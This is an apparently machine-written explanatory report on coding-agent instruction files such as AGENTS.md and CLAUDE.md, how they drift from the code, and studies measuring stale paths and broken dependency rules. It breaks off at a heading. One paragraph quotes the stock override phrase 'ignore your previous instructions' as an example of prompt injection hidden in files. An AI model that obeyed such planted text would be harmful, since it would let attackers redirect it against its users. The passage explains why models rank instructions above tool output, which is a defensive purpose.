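# Outdated instruction files for coding agents: how descriptions of a codebase drift from the code, and what follows

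## What instruction files are and how they come to be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a code repository (a software project's files and their history of changes) and run commands in it. Developers describe a task in plain words, such as fixing a bug or adding a button, and the agent searches the code, changes files and runs the tests before reporting back. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showed traces of agent use by early 2026.

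A coding agent's model begins every session with no memory of the project, so developers write an instruction file to avoid explaining the same things each time. This is a text file in the repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that goes into the agent's session at the start. It typically lists the commands that build and test the project, the main folders and the coding conventions the team wants followed. Much of that text describes code, and it becomes wrong when a team renames a folder or replaces a library without updating the file. Drift is the gap between the file's description and the actual code.

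### The files and who uses them

Which file an agent reads depends on the tool. OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, while Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has dropped its own .cursorrules format in favour of AGENTS.md, as Treude and Baltes report in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). GitHub Copilot's coding agent reads its own .github/copilot-instructions.md as well as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

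Anthropic's Claude Code was the last of these agents to support AGENTS.md. It read only CLAUDE.md until September 18, 2026, when Anthropic added AGENTS.md support, according to its changelog. By default, it still reads AGENTS.md only where it finds no CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, a CLAUDE.local.md, which developers use for private notes and keep out of the shared repository, also counts as a CLAUDE.md for this purpose. A developer who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md therefore stops Claude Code from loading the team's file on that machine.

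Claude Code and Codex also load a user-level instruction file, which is kept in the user's settings folder and applies to every project that user opens. Large projects may have further files in subfolders. Codex joins them all into one text, with the user-level file first and the file closest to the working folder last, so that the most specific guidance takes precedence. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, so in a project with very long files the most specific guidance is the first to be left out. Claude Code joins its files in a similar order, but according to its documentation, the model "may pick one arbitrarily" if two instructions contradict each other.

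The best figures on adoption in popular open-source software come from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), which checked all 22,854 repositories that GitHub's search returned in October 2026 for thirteen programming languages, at least 1,000 stars (a star is a user's public bookmark) and recent activity. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the top folder. The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest tier to 59.6% of the 89 most-starred projects, and varied by language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found much higher shares, 66.2% in the more popular half of its sample and 50.2% in the other half, but it drew its 1,000 repositories from projects to which agents had already submitted changes, and it also counted Copilot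 and Cursor files. Neither study covers private company code.

Many projects keep more than one instruction file. Of the 6,006 adopters in the census, 2,388 had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. Usually one points to the other, but 598 projects maintained two separate texts, which can disagree. Shanto and colleagues give the example of Dawarich, an application that records a user's location history. Its AGENTS.md instructs agents to check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome. The difference may be deliberate, but with default settings Codex would read the first file and Claude Code the second, so the two agents would format the same code by different rules.

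A typical set of instructions is short, with a median of 818 words in the census. Agents write some of this text. Claude Code and Codex each have a command, /init, that makes the agent examine the project and draft the file, and 15.8% of the instruction sets had the signature of such a draft.

### What the model receives

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, loads the files, runs the tools and passes the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the contents of a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle repeats until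 the model returns a final message.

By the time the model writes its first new line of code, its prompt holds texts of quite different origin. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, set out the order for Claude Code:

1. The system prompt, which Anthropic writes.
2. A user message that the harness inserts, with the user-level file and then the project's CLAUDE.md. A preamble introduces both. It tells the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that "you MUST follow them exactly as written".
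3. The task that the user typed.
4. Tool output, meaning text the model receives as the result of an action. The project's code arrives here, and only in the pieces that the agent chose to open.

Codex CLI follows much the same plan. It puts AGENTS.md into a message with the user's role, under a heading that names the folder, and wraps the content in a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. It adds no emphatic preamble. Training seems to do some of that work instead, since OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* notes that the model "has been trained to closely adhere to these instructions". (The guide describes a separate message for each file. Xu and Wu, who tested a later version, found the user-level file and the project file in a single message, so such details probably change between releases.)

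Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md in milder terms than its own preamble does, calling it "context, not enforced configuration". Both descriptions are accurate, because nothing in the harness blocks a model that ignores a line in the file. A team that needs a guarantee has to write a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. The file does persist through long sessions. When a conversation outgrows the available space and the harness replaces it with a summary, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and restores it in full, including any errors.

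Model makers also train their models to rank these inputs. Under this instruction hierarchy, as Xu and Wu summarise it, a model follows system and user messages ahead of tool output. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. The ranking is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will open. Agents still act on tool output where no instruction covers the matter. But a sentence in AGENTS.md about the code ranks as an instruction, while the code itself ranks as tool output. Xu and Wu found that agents mostly follow the file when the two conflict, and they attribute this to the ranking. The ranking need not settle every case, because an instruction can also tell the agent to follow the code. For example,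 the starting prompt that OpenAI's guide recommends for Codex models tells them to "conform to the codebase conventions".

### Kinds of line

An invented AGENTS.md for a small online shop, written in Python, might contain these nine lines:

```
1. Run the invoice tests with `pytest tests/invoices`.
2. Database queries live in `shop/storage/`.
3. To add a payment provider, copy `shop/providers/example.py`
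   and list the new file in `shop/providers/registry.py`.
4. Return `None` when a lookup finds nothing.
5. Code in `shop/core/` must not import from `shop/web/`.
6. Do not import `requests`; use `httpx`.
7. The gateway checks every login token, so page handlers
   need not check it again.
8. Run the tests before you commit.
9. Ask before you add a new dependency.
```

| Line | Kind | What has to be true of the code |
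|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command | The folder `tests/invoices` exists and holds the invoice tests |
| 2 | Location | Database queries are in `shop/storage/` |
| 3 | Procedure | Both files exist, and a new provider needs no further step |
| 4 | Coding convention | Existing lookups return `None` and do not raise an error |
| 5 | Dependency rule | No file in `shop/core/` imports from `shop/web/` |
| 6 | Dependency rule | No file still imports `requests` |
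| 7 | Security statement | The gateway does check every token |
| 8 | Rule of conduct | Nothing, as long as there are tests |
| 9 | Rule of conduct | Nothing |

The first three lines all contain path claims, statements that a named file or folder exists in the repository. A program can test these by checking whether the path exists. It can also test a dependency rule, which sets which parts of the code may import (load and use) which others, by reading the import statements at the top of each source file. Line 7 is harder to test because someone has to read and understand the gateway's code, and a wrong answer there does more harm than a failed command.

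A line's grammar is a poor guide to whether it can become wrong. Only lines 2 and 7 look like descriptions. Lines 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are commands, like lines 8 and 9, but unlike those two, each depends on a fact about the code. Xu and Wu give the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but records how the code looked when someone wrote it. If the team later moves to Python's logging library, the command stays in the file but no longer matches the code. "Run the tests before you commit" can't become outdated in this way because it doesn't depend on how the code is written.

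In the average repository in Zarzycki's census, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as bare commands and pointers to other documents. A language model assigned these labels, and a human reviewer agreed with it on rule versus description in 82–83% of cases, so these figures are approximate. Descriptions and references together make up nearly half of the statements. Some rules, like lines 4 to 6 above, also depend on a fact, but the census does not count them separately. The share of statements that a change to the code could make false may therefore well be more than half, though some descriptions, such as a sentence on what the project is for, will stay true through almost any change.

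Specific instructions are more useful to an agent than general ones, but they are also more likely to become false when the code changes. Anthropic's documentation recommends instructions "concrete enough to verify", such as a line that names the folder where the request handlers live rather than one that asks the agent to keep files organised. Moving that folder can make the first line false, but not the second.

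### Three ways of being wrong

Treude and Baltes call the growing gap between file and code "context rot". They acknowledge that most people already use the phrase for the decline in a model's performance as its input grows longer. The two problems have little to do with each other, since a file's length doesn't determine whether it is up to date. Only the first meaning matters here.

One kind of error is the stale instruction, a line that was correct when written but that a later change to the code made wrong. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found one in pyflow, a framework for analysing programs. Its AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 the maintainers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`, then edited AGENTS.md twice without changing the command. Xu and Wu traced a similar lapse in OpenAI's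 repository for Codex CLI, where for 24 days an AGENTS.md contained an instruction to update a document that the developers had already deleted.

Other lines were already wrong when they were added. Ghimire and Damian compared the instruction files of 3,346 projects with the code and its history. They found old names of files that someone had already renamed (skill.md instead of SKILL.md), folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and files that seem to be invented. They estimate that slightly more than half of the wrong claims about paths were wrong from the start.

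A target rule describes the code a team wants, which existing code does not yet match. One project in the same study forbids any import of Material UI, a library of ready-made interface parts, and adds that the team is "actively removing" it. Plenty of the project's code still imported the library when the rule was added, so the rule misdescribed that code while correctly stating what the team wanted in new code. Software architecture researchers distinguish prescriptive architecture (what should be) from descriptive architecture (what is), and Ghimire and Damian observe that instruction files mix both in one list, usually without labeling them.

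Line 6 of the invented file, the ban on `requests`, could be wrong in any of three ways. The shop may have switched to `httpx` and since switched back, the author may have misremembered which library the shop used, or the switch may be under way with half the files still to be converted. In each case, a search of today's code finds a forbidden import. The project's history can be used to identify a stale line, because a stale line was true in the commit (the recorded change) that added it. It can't be used to distinguish a mistake from a goal not yet reached, since both were false when added, and only the team knows which one it meant. The wording seldom helps, as 74.0% of directives in Zarzycki's census came without a reason.

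A stale or mistaken line calls for a change to the file, while a line that states a target calls for a change to the code. An agent that rewrites a target to match the old code would undo a decision the team has already made.

All three kinds of error can last because nothing routinely tests the text. As Treude and Baltes point out, compilers and automated tests constantly exercise code, so mistakes there tend to surface quickly, whereas mistakes in documentation remain until somebody notices them. Human readers provide a weak check. According to Ghimire and Damian, a person who can't find a folder at the location given in the README (a project's introductory page for people) will ask a colleague, but an agent may act on the same error without asking, and will encounter it again in the next session.

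### Documentation debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for a shortcut that causes extra work until someone fixes it. Documentation debt applies the idea to outdated documents. The principal is the work needed to correct the text, and the interest is the extra work the text causes until then. Mehtiyev and colleagues show both with the pyflow command. They planted a small bug in the project and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix it three times, once with the stale command in AGENTS.md, once with the correct one and once with the line deleted. All three runs fixed the bug in the same way, but checking the fix took one tool call with the correct command, two with no command, and three with the stale one, which pointed to a folder that no longer existed and so ran no tests.

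Correcting the file would take a one-line edit, and leaving it wrong led to two extra tool calls. That is a small effect, and the researchers picked these runs to illustrate a typical outcome. But the harness loads the file in every session, and the agent didn't correct the line, so the next task that needs those tests will probably involve the extra calls again. The person who set the task sees a fixed bug and passing tests. They don't see the extra calls, so they have no reason to look for the cause.

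The debt metaphor is imperfect in two ways. First, a stale line causes extra work only when an agent's task involves it, whereas interest on a loan accrues regardless. A wrong test command will therefore affect far more sessions than a wrong note about a rarely opened folder. Second, with a target rule, the debt is in the old code that has yet to change, so editing the instruction file does not reduce it. Ghimire and Damian suggest reading such rules as unlabeled records of that debt.

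## How often the paths and names in the files are wrong

Roughly 2% of the folders and files that instruction files mention do not exist at the stated location. The best evidence comes from two surveys of public repositories. Treude and Baltes searched for outdated names of all kinds, including functions, libraries and scripts. Ghimire and Damian checked claims about paths and traced each one through its project's history. (They also tested dependency rules, which failed much more often.) Both surveys found low error rates per statement. But a repository's instruction files can contain dozens of names, and Treude and Baltes flagged at least one outdated name in 23% of repositories.

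The two surveys drew on the same collection of projects, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) describe the collection in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*. In March 2026 they searched GitHub for projects with a licence, at least two contributors, at least ten stars and a commit in the past six months. Projects also had to be at least 18 months old and have at least 352 commits, and a language model was used to remove tutorials and toy projects. Of the 36,710 projects that remained, 4,463 had an instruction file. The collection therefore excludes private code and young projects, where folders probably move more often.

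### Names that have vanished from the code

Treude and Baltes used DOCER, a program that Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, built for READMEs and wikis. It relies on a simple idea: if a name used to occur in the code and no longer does, any document that still uses the name is probably out of date. (A version that runs on every proposed change to a project followed in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023).) Treude and Baltes took 356 repositories at random, with all 612 of their instruction files, and put each file through five steps:

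1. Clone the repository, which means copying it with its history.
2. Extract every string in the current instruction file that looks like the name of a code element. DOCER does this with a list of search patterns, one of which matches any text between backticks.
3. Search for each string in the code as it stood at the commit that first added the instruction file. This search skips READMEs and instruction files, because a name that occurs only there shows nothing about the code.
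4. Search for each string again in the current code.
5. Compare the two results. A string that was in the code then and is missing now counts as stale, and one that is in the code now counts as valid. A string found at neither point counts as noise, and the procedure drops it.

For example, a CLAUDE.md in Dagu, a tool for running scheduled jobs, mentions a function called `runDAGs` that is no longer in the code. The function existed when the developers added the file, but someone apparently renamed it while rewriting the user interface. Other confirmed cases include references to a conversion script that is no longer in the mistral.rs repository and to a library, `tsyringe`, that one of Microsoft's projects no longer uses.

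The extraction step produced 29,454 strings, of which 18,048 were in the code at the file's first commit. Of those, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared. The missing strings were spread over 82 of the 356 repositories, or 23.0% (18.8% to 27.2% allowing for sampling error). The share of strings that had disappeared hardly varied by file type, at 1.04% for AGENTS.md and 1.42% for both CLAUDE.md and Copilot's files.

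One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the 230 alarms by hand and judged 32 to be genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. The false alarms arose because DOCER's patterns also match ordinary English words, which may appear in the code at one time and not at another. If 64% of all 230 alarms are genuine, as in the sample, about 147 names were stale, or 0.8% of those checked.

The share of repositories needs a different correction, because a repository with several alarms counts as affected if even one of them is real. At least half of the 82 repositories had only one alarm. If false alarms are spread evenly across repositories, between 15% and 19% of the sample had a stale name. This estimate is rough because it is based on one person's reading of 50 cases.

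The procedure also undercounts wrong names. Suppose a team creates AGENTS.md in March, adds a module in May and describes it in the file, then deletes the module in July. The module's name was not in the code at the file's first commit and is not there today, so the procedure drops it as noise. It also drops names that were wrong from the start, so the 1.27% covers only stale names, and not all of them.

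Tan and colleagues originally compared today's code with the code at the document's last update, whereas Treude and Baltes compared it with the code at the instruction file's first commit. With the original method, any edit made to the document after the code changed stops an outdated reference from being flagged, even if the edit was to an unrelated line. The stale test command in pyflow remained through two such edits.

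For comparison, Tan and colleagues found that 3.9% of the code references in the READMEs and wikis of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects were outdated, and had been for 4.7 years on average. Instruction files have a lower rate, but they haven't existed long enough to collect errors that old, so the difference may be due more to their age than to how well people maintain them.

### Paths that do not exist

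Ghimire and Damian took every project in the collection whose main instruction file contained at least one path claim, which gave them 3,346 projects and 3,602 files. Their program extracted paths written as code, such as `src/server/routes/`, and the entries in folder diagrams. It skipped web addresses, placeholders and anything Git was configured to ignore. It looked for each path among the project's files as they stood in early 2026.

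A path counted as found even if it matched only the end of a longer one, so `src/routes/` would pass in a project that only has `packages/api/src/routes/`. This avoids penalising a file that describes one package of a large repository. It seems to let few errors through, since the researchers checked 100 accepted claims and found 99 correct.

The program could not find the path in 2,182 of 41,090 path claims (5.3%). One of the researchers checked a random 180 of these, starting from labels that a language model had proposed, and confirmed 76 as wrong statements about the repository. Of the rest, 53 were not repository paths, 20 were placeholders or examples, 18 came from the program misreading the text, and 13 were files that a build generates or that Git ignores. The program's precision, the share of the claims it flagged that were real errors, was 0.42. Multiplying 5.3% by 0.42 gives an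 estimated error rate of 2.2% (1.9% to 2.6%).

The same correction narrows the gap between instruction files and READMEs. The program could not find 12.2% of the paths in READMEs from the same projects, more than twice the share for instruction files. But READMEs often show paths that readers will have in their own projects, and only 29% of the missing README paths were real errors. The corrected error rate for READMEs is therefore 3.5% (2.7% to 4.6%). Among the 453 projects where both documents contain path claims, the corrected rates are about 2.1% for instruction files and 3.3% for READMEs, which the researchers treat as similar.

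Instruction files and READMEs differ far more in how many paths they contain than in how often those paths are wrong. Only 521 READMEs had any path claims, for a total of 1,857, while the instruction files had 22 times that total. A team that writes an AGENTS.md therefore has many more statements that a code change can make false, even if each one is about as reliable as a line in the README.

Surveys without a manual check can produce much higher figures. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, examined 452 of GitHub's most-starred repositories in October 2026. In the instruction files he found, 32% of the strings that looked like paths matched nothing in the repository. The share fell to 19% when he counted only strings with a slash and left out build folders and bare file extensions.

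Much of the gap between 19% and 5.3% probably comes from the matching rules. Gholinejad's program looked for a path only from the top folder or from the instruction file's own folder, so a correct mention of a file deeper in the project could count as missing. He also studied a different set of projects, all with more than 50,000 stars. Nobody checked how many of the unmatched strings were errors, so the figure is best read as a count of lines worth inspecting. Gholinejad calls them mismatches, even though he offers a plugin meant to keep project knowledge current.

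### Wrong from the start, or gone stale

A path can be missing because someone moved or deleted it, or because it was never there. Ghimire and Damian distinguished these cases by checking the commit that added each claim. Of the 2,182 missing paths, 1,737 never existed while the claim was in the file, and 445 existed when someone wrote the claim.

After correcting for noise, an estimated 56% of the real errors (roughly 540) were wrong when written, and 44% (roughly 420) went stale. The raw counts would put the first share at 80%, but most of the noise is among the paths that never existed, which include placeholders and examples. Only 31% of the inspected paths in that group were real errors, compared with 30 of the 32 inspected paths that had once existed.

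The 420 stale paths are about 1.0% of all path claims. That is close to the 0.8% of names that were genuinely stale in Treude and Baltes's sample, although the two surveys counted different things by different methods. Most of the remaining difference comes from errors that DOCER, by design, can't detect.

*The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme version of the same pattern in the ordinary documentation of 59 Python projects that present themselves as "cognitive architectures", meaning AI systems with parts named after mental faculties. Of 186 documented code paths that were missing from the code, 159 had never existed in any commit. The researchers attribute this to developers describing modules they plan to build as if they already existed. This niche is small and may be unusually prone to grand plans, but some errors in instruction files have the same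 origin, such as the folders from layouts that nobody built.

Ghimire and Damian argue that checking a file when it is written might catch more errors than a tool that watches for later changes, because so many errors are present on the first day. An agent could probably recover from 27 of the 76 confirmed errors by searching for the file's name, since a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository.

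### How quickly paths go stale, and who fixes them

To measure how fast correct claims become wrong, Ghimire and Damian replayed each file's history commit by commit. They followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, including many that people later removed from the files. Half of the claims could be followed for 1.7 months or less. Of all the claims, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale while they were being followed.

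Some claims were followed for much longer than others, so the researchers also give a rate per claim-month (one claim followed for one month). The rate was 0.99 per 100 claim-months, meaning that about one in 100 correct path claims would become wrong in a month. In projects where the README also contained path claims, the rates for the two documents were almost the same, at 1.86 and 1.83.

Of the claims that went stale, half did so within 20 days of being written, and only 16% lasted more than three months. Short records exaggerate this pattern because they miss later failures, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. The published rate implies that the average claim had 2.6 months of recorded history. If the risk of going stale had been constant over that time, half of the failures would have taken at least 40 days to occur. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams may still be reorganising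 the code when they write the file.

By the end of the record, developers or their agents had corrected or removed 706 of the 1,151 stale claims, or 61%. In 61% of those cases, the text changed in the same commit as the code. About 430 claims therefore count as "gone stale" although no saved version of the project contained the error. Overall, the files were better maintained than research on documentation would suggest. The researchers think this may be because an agent that relies on a wrong path fails visibly, and because an agent that moves code may update the file itself.

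A claim is less likely to be fixed once it has outlasted the code change that made it wrong. Of roughly 720 such claims, 445 were still in the file at the end, and half of those had been wrong for at least 59 days. Only 8% of all fixes came more than 30 days after the path disappeared. Late fixes require someone to return to the file, and 38% of the files had never been edited after they were created.

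People fixed 73% of the stale claims in AGENTS.md files and 59% in CLAUDE.md files, but only 43% in Copilot's instruction files. Claims in a section on the project's structure went stale about half as often as claims elsewhere (0.72 against 1.53 per 100 claim-months). There was little sign that files written by agents contain more invented paths. The program failed to find 4.9% of paths in files whose first commit carried a visible trace of an agent, compared with 5.5% in other files. Those two figures are uncorrected, so a small difference between them means little.

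### From wrong statements to affected projects

An error rate of 1% or 2% sounds negligible, while "nearly a quarter of repositories" sounds serious. Both can describe the same data. The share of affected projects also depends heavily on what counts as an error:

| What the survey counted | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| At least one path that the program could not find, noise included (Ghimire and Damian) | 28% |
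| At least one name that DOCER marked as stale (Treude and Baltes) | 23.0% |
| At least one correct path claim that later went stale, fixed or not (Ghimire and Damian) | 12% |
| At least one stale path claim still in the file at the end (Ghimire and Damian) | 6.8% |

If a project's files contain *n* names, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being stale, the chance that at least one is stale is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The repositories in Treude and Baltes's sample averaged 51 names that DOCER could check. With *n* at 51 and *p* at 1.27%, the formula gives a 48% chance of at least one stale name.

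The observed 23.0% is only half of that because stale names cluster, so the same number of errors affects fewer repositories. When a team rewrites part of a program, several names can disappear at once, and some files contain far more names than others. The 230 stale names averaged almost three per affected repository, and one repository had 20.

The older survey of READMEs and wikis shows the effect of *n*. Tan and colleagues found outdated references in 28.9% of the most popular projects but in only 5.4% of the projects that Google publishes. The error rates per reference were much closer, at 3.9% and 2.7%. The popular projects had more references that could be wrong, averaging 220 per project, against 26 for Google's.

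Treude and Baltes's 23.0% is much higher than the 6.8% at the bottom of the table partly because it covers names of every kind and includes false alarms. For the 6.8%, Ghimire and Damian counted only paths, about 13 per project, and nearly all of their stale cases were real.

The same formula works with the monthly rate. If a file has nine path claims, the median number per project, and each has a constant 0.99% chance of going stale in any month, then over 1.7 months the file accumulates 9 × 1.7 = 15.3 claim-months. The chance that at least one claim goes stale is 1 − 0.9901^15.3, or about 14%. In the data, this happened in 12% of projects. The two figures are close partly by chance, since many projects have more than nine claims, which raises the true share, while clustering lowers it.

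The formula does not give a reliable forecast for a full year. For nine claims over twelve months, or 108 claim-months, it gives 66%, but the rate comes mostly from the first weeks of a claim's life, when the risk seems to be highest. Half of the files had a record of 67 days or less. Teams also keep changing the text. In the survey, they deleted 4,776 claims while the paths still existed, and presumably added others. Even if the 66% were right, it would be the share of files in which a claim had gone stale at some point. The share with a stale claim at any one time would be lower, because people fix most of them.

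The evidence on older files is limited and mixed. In Gholinejad's snapshot, files that had stood unchanged through more commits did not contain a larger share of unmatched paths, but his measure is noisy and could hide a real trend. Tan and colleagues searched the full history of 800 popular projects and found that 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some time. Instruction files may well reach a similar figure eventually, but nobody has followed them long enough to know.

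### Errors that a search for names cannot find

Both surveys tested whether the things named in a file exist, not whether the file describes them correctly. The invented AGENTS.md for the online shop contains the line "Database queries live in `shop/storage/`". If the team moves the queries to another folder but leaves a few old files behind, the path still exists and the line passes. The statement that the gateway checks every login token contains no path, so Ghimire and Damian's method would not test it.

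A search for names can also produce the opposite error. The shop's instruction file forbids importing `requests`. Once the team has converted the last code file that imports it, the name may no longer appear in the code, and DOCER would then mark the rule as stale even though the code now follows it.

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads only when a task calls for them. Language models wrote skills for 57 repositories, and a program checked that the paths and names in them existed. An expert then reviewed the text, because a name can be correct while the advice around it is wrong. Compared with a later official release of each project, the skills contained obsolete lines in all 105 cases, with a median of 92 lines. The causes included changed default settings and changed behaviour as well as missing files. This is not an estimate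 of how often ordinary instruction files are wrong, because the researchers selected the releases and each case involved about eleven skills on average.

Documentation of individual functions gives a rough idea of how common errors of meaning can be. *DocPrism* (2025) used a tool to check 1,991 pieces of code against their documentation and confirmed an error in 211 of them, about 11%. In one case the documentation promised the highest index plus one, but the code returned the highest index. Contradictions of this kind made up 47% of the errors, features that the code lacked another 30%, and mismatched names only 4%. Instruction files describe a project more broadly, so the 11% can't be applied to them. But if their errors are distributed in a similar way, a survey of names and paths finds only a small part of them.

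Ghimire and Damian also left out instruction files in subfolders and those shorter than 20 lines. Neither survey covers company code, and there is no good basis for guessing whether instruction files there contain more errors or fewer. A company may review its files more strictly than a volunteer project does, or it may reorganise its code more often without updating them.

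## Architecture rules that the code already breaks

Rules about which parts of a program may import which others are wrong far more often than claims about paths. Ghimire and Damian tested 184 of these dependency rules and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, whereas only about 2% of path claims were wrong. The code that broke a rule was usually older than the rule.

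One project written in Go has the line "Do not import encoding/json in business code". The package it names is part of Go's standard library and converts data to and from JSON, a common text format. When the line went into the instruction file, the project's code already had 107 imports that broke it, and the count was still 107 in early 2026, when the record ends. The study gives several other examples:

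| What the rule forbids | Language | Offending imports when written | Offending imports in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any import of Material UI, which the team is "actively removing" | TypeScript | 132 | 74 |
| Imports of `hsfs` or `hsml` by `hopsworks_common` | Python | 127 | 124 |
| Imports of `encoding/json` by business code | Go | 107 | 107 |
| Imports of `aglib` by code in `pwndbg/dbg_mod/` | Python | 30 | 31 |
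| Falling back on `serde_json` in place of Norito | Rust | 24 | 24 |
| Any use of the old folder `pkg/og/`, which is "being phased out" | Go | 21 | 21 |
| Imports of one protocol module by another | Java | 0 | 0 |

Of the 184 rules, 58 restrict the use of an outside library and 126 separate parts of the project from each other, often into layers. In VS Code, for example, general utilities belong in the bottom layer, `src/vs/base/`. *ContextCov* (2026), which presents a tool for turning such rules into automatic checks, describes an agent that has to add a function that tidies up file paths. The agent might put it in a higher layer, next to the code that calls it. This would break the rule, but ordinary tests would still pass because the function would work there.

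### From a sentence to a test

A program can't test a sentence like "the GUI must not import the database code" until someone has worked out which folders it means. Ghimire and Damian did this in stages:

1. A keyword filter searched the instruction files for words such as "never", "must not" or "only" near phrases such as "import" or "depend on", and for statements about layers. It found 1,645 candidate sentences in 875 projects.
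2. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, picked out 357 sentences that state a dependency rule. For each one it listed the folders the rule covers, any exempt folders, and the folders or packages the rule forbids. It had the project's folder list to work from, and it marked a rule as uncheckable if it couldn't match the wording to real folders. That left 176 sentences.
3. Ghimire compared each structured rule with the original sentence and the repository, and corrected or rejected it where necessary. Some sentences held more than one rule. After splitting these and removing duplicates, the researchers had 184 rules from 115 projects.
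4. An import checker, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, read the import statements in the source files and reported any that a rule forbids. It examined the code at the commit that added the rule and again at the end of the record.

The invented online shop has the rule "Code in `shop/core/` must not import from `shop/web/`". The rule's structured form would name `shop/core/` as the covered folder and `shop/web/` as the forbidden one, with no exemptions. If `shop/core/orders.py` contained the line `from shop.web import session`, the checker would report that line.

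The checker skips tests, examples and scripts, because teams usually mean their rules for production code. It also misses dependencies that a program loads only while running. It never checked about half of the 357 rule sentences, so the 18% applies to the more explicit rules, which may not be typical.

### Broken on the first day

The checker found that 129 of the 184 rules held throughout, 51 were already broken when they were written, and only 4 held at first but were broken later.

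Ghimire then inspected all 51 and confirmed 33. In most of the other 18, the structured form left out part of what the author meant, such as an exception in the settings of the project's linter (a program that checks source code against fixed rules). A second reviewer, who could see Ghimire's labels, agreed with 49 of the 51.

The checker also missed breaks in 5 of a sample of 40 rules that seemed to hold. If the same proportion applies to all 129 such rules, about 16 more are broken, and the total rises from 18% to roughly a quarter. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is about 22% to 36%. Some of the missed breaks may have appeared after the rule was written, so the higher figure counts rules broken at any point.

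For 26 of the 33 confirmed rules, every import that broke the rule was in the code before the project had an instruction file. Agents don't seem to have written most of these rules, since 24 of the 33 were added in commits with no visible trace of an agent. In three projects, though, agent-assisted commits added both the rule and some of the code that broke it.

Of the 51 rules flagged at the start, 50 were still flagged at the end. By contrast, many wrong paths were once right, and teams fixed most of the stale ones. This is partly because correcting a path takes a small edit to a text file, while making the code obey the `encoding/json` rule could mean changing dozens of source files. The record is also too short to show much of a slow clean-up. Slow repair is normal even where people monitor the architecture. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study by Buckley and colleagues (2015)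 in which fewer than half of the detected violations were gone four months later, and the architects often changed the model of the design rather than the code.

### New breaks by agents and by people

The old code explains most of the broken rules, but agents could still be adding to the problem. To find out, Ghimire and Damian examined every later commit that changed a file covered by one of the rules, a total of 7,480 commits in 96 projects. They counted 1,728 of these as agent-assisted because the commit message, the author's account or the pull request (the proposal to merge the change) carried a visible trace of an agent.

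| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that could have broken a rule | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Commits the checker flagged | 7 | 23 |
| Commits confirmed as adding a break | 5 | 9 |
| Confirmed share | 0.29% | 0.16% |
| Commits that removed offending imports | 2 | 27 |

The rate for agent-assisted commits is about 1.8 times the rate for other commits, but it is based on 14 breaks. One of those breaks brought a GUI toolkit into a layer that was supposed to work without one. Projects differ in how strict their rules are and how much they use agents, so the researchers also compared the two groups within each project. The odds of a break were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2 (*p* = 0.21), so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. Leaving out a single project could move the estimate to anywhere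 between 1.9 and 5.4.

The difference in repairs is in the same direction. If agent-assisted commits had removed offending imports as often as the others did, about 7 of them would have done so instead of 2. If the commits were independent, a result that low would be fairly unlikely by chance. But commits from the same project tend to be alike, and one person working through a migration could account for many of the 27.

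The "other" group contains some agent work, because some agents leave no trace and 3 of the 53 "other" commits that the researchers inspected turned out to have one. This would tend to hide a difference between the groups. But the study counts breaks per commit, not per new import. If agent-assisted commits are larger or more often add features, they have more chances to break a rule, and their higher rate might be a poor measure of how well agents follow instructions. The low rates in both groups don't prove obedience to the rules either, because many commits that touch a covered file have no reason to import anything.

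The researchers estimate that a study would need about 54,000 such commits, or around 100 confirmed breaks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. That is seven times the present sample. The estimate doesn't account for how similar commits within a project are, so the number needed is probably higher.

### Goals, or mistakes

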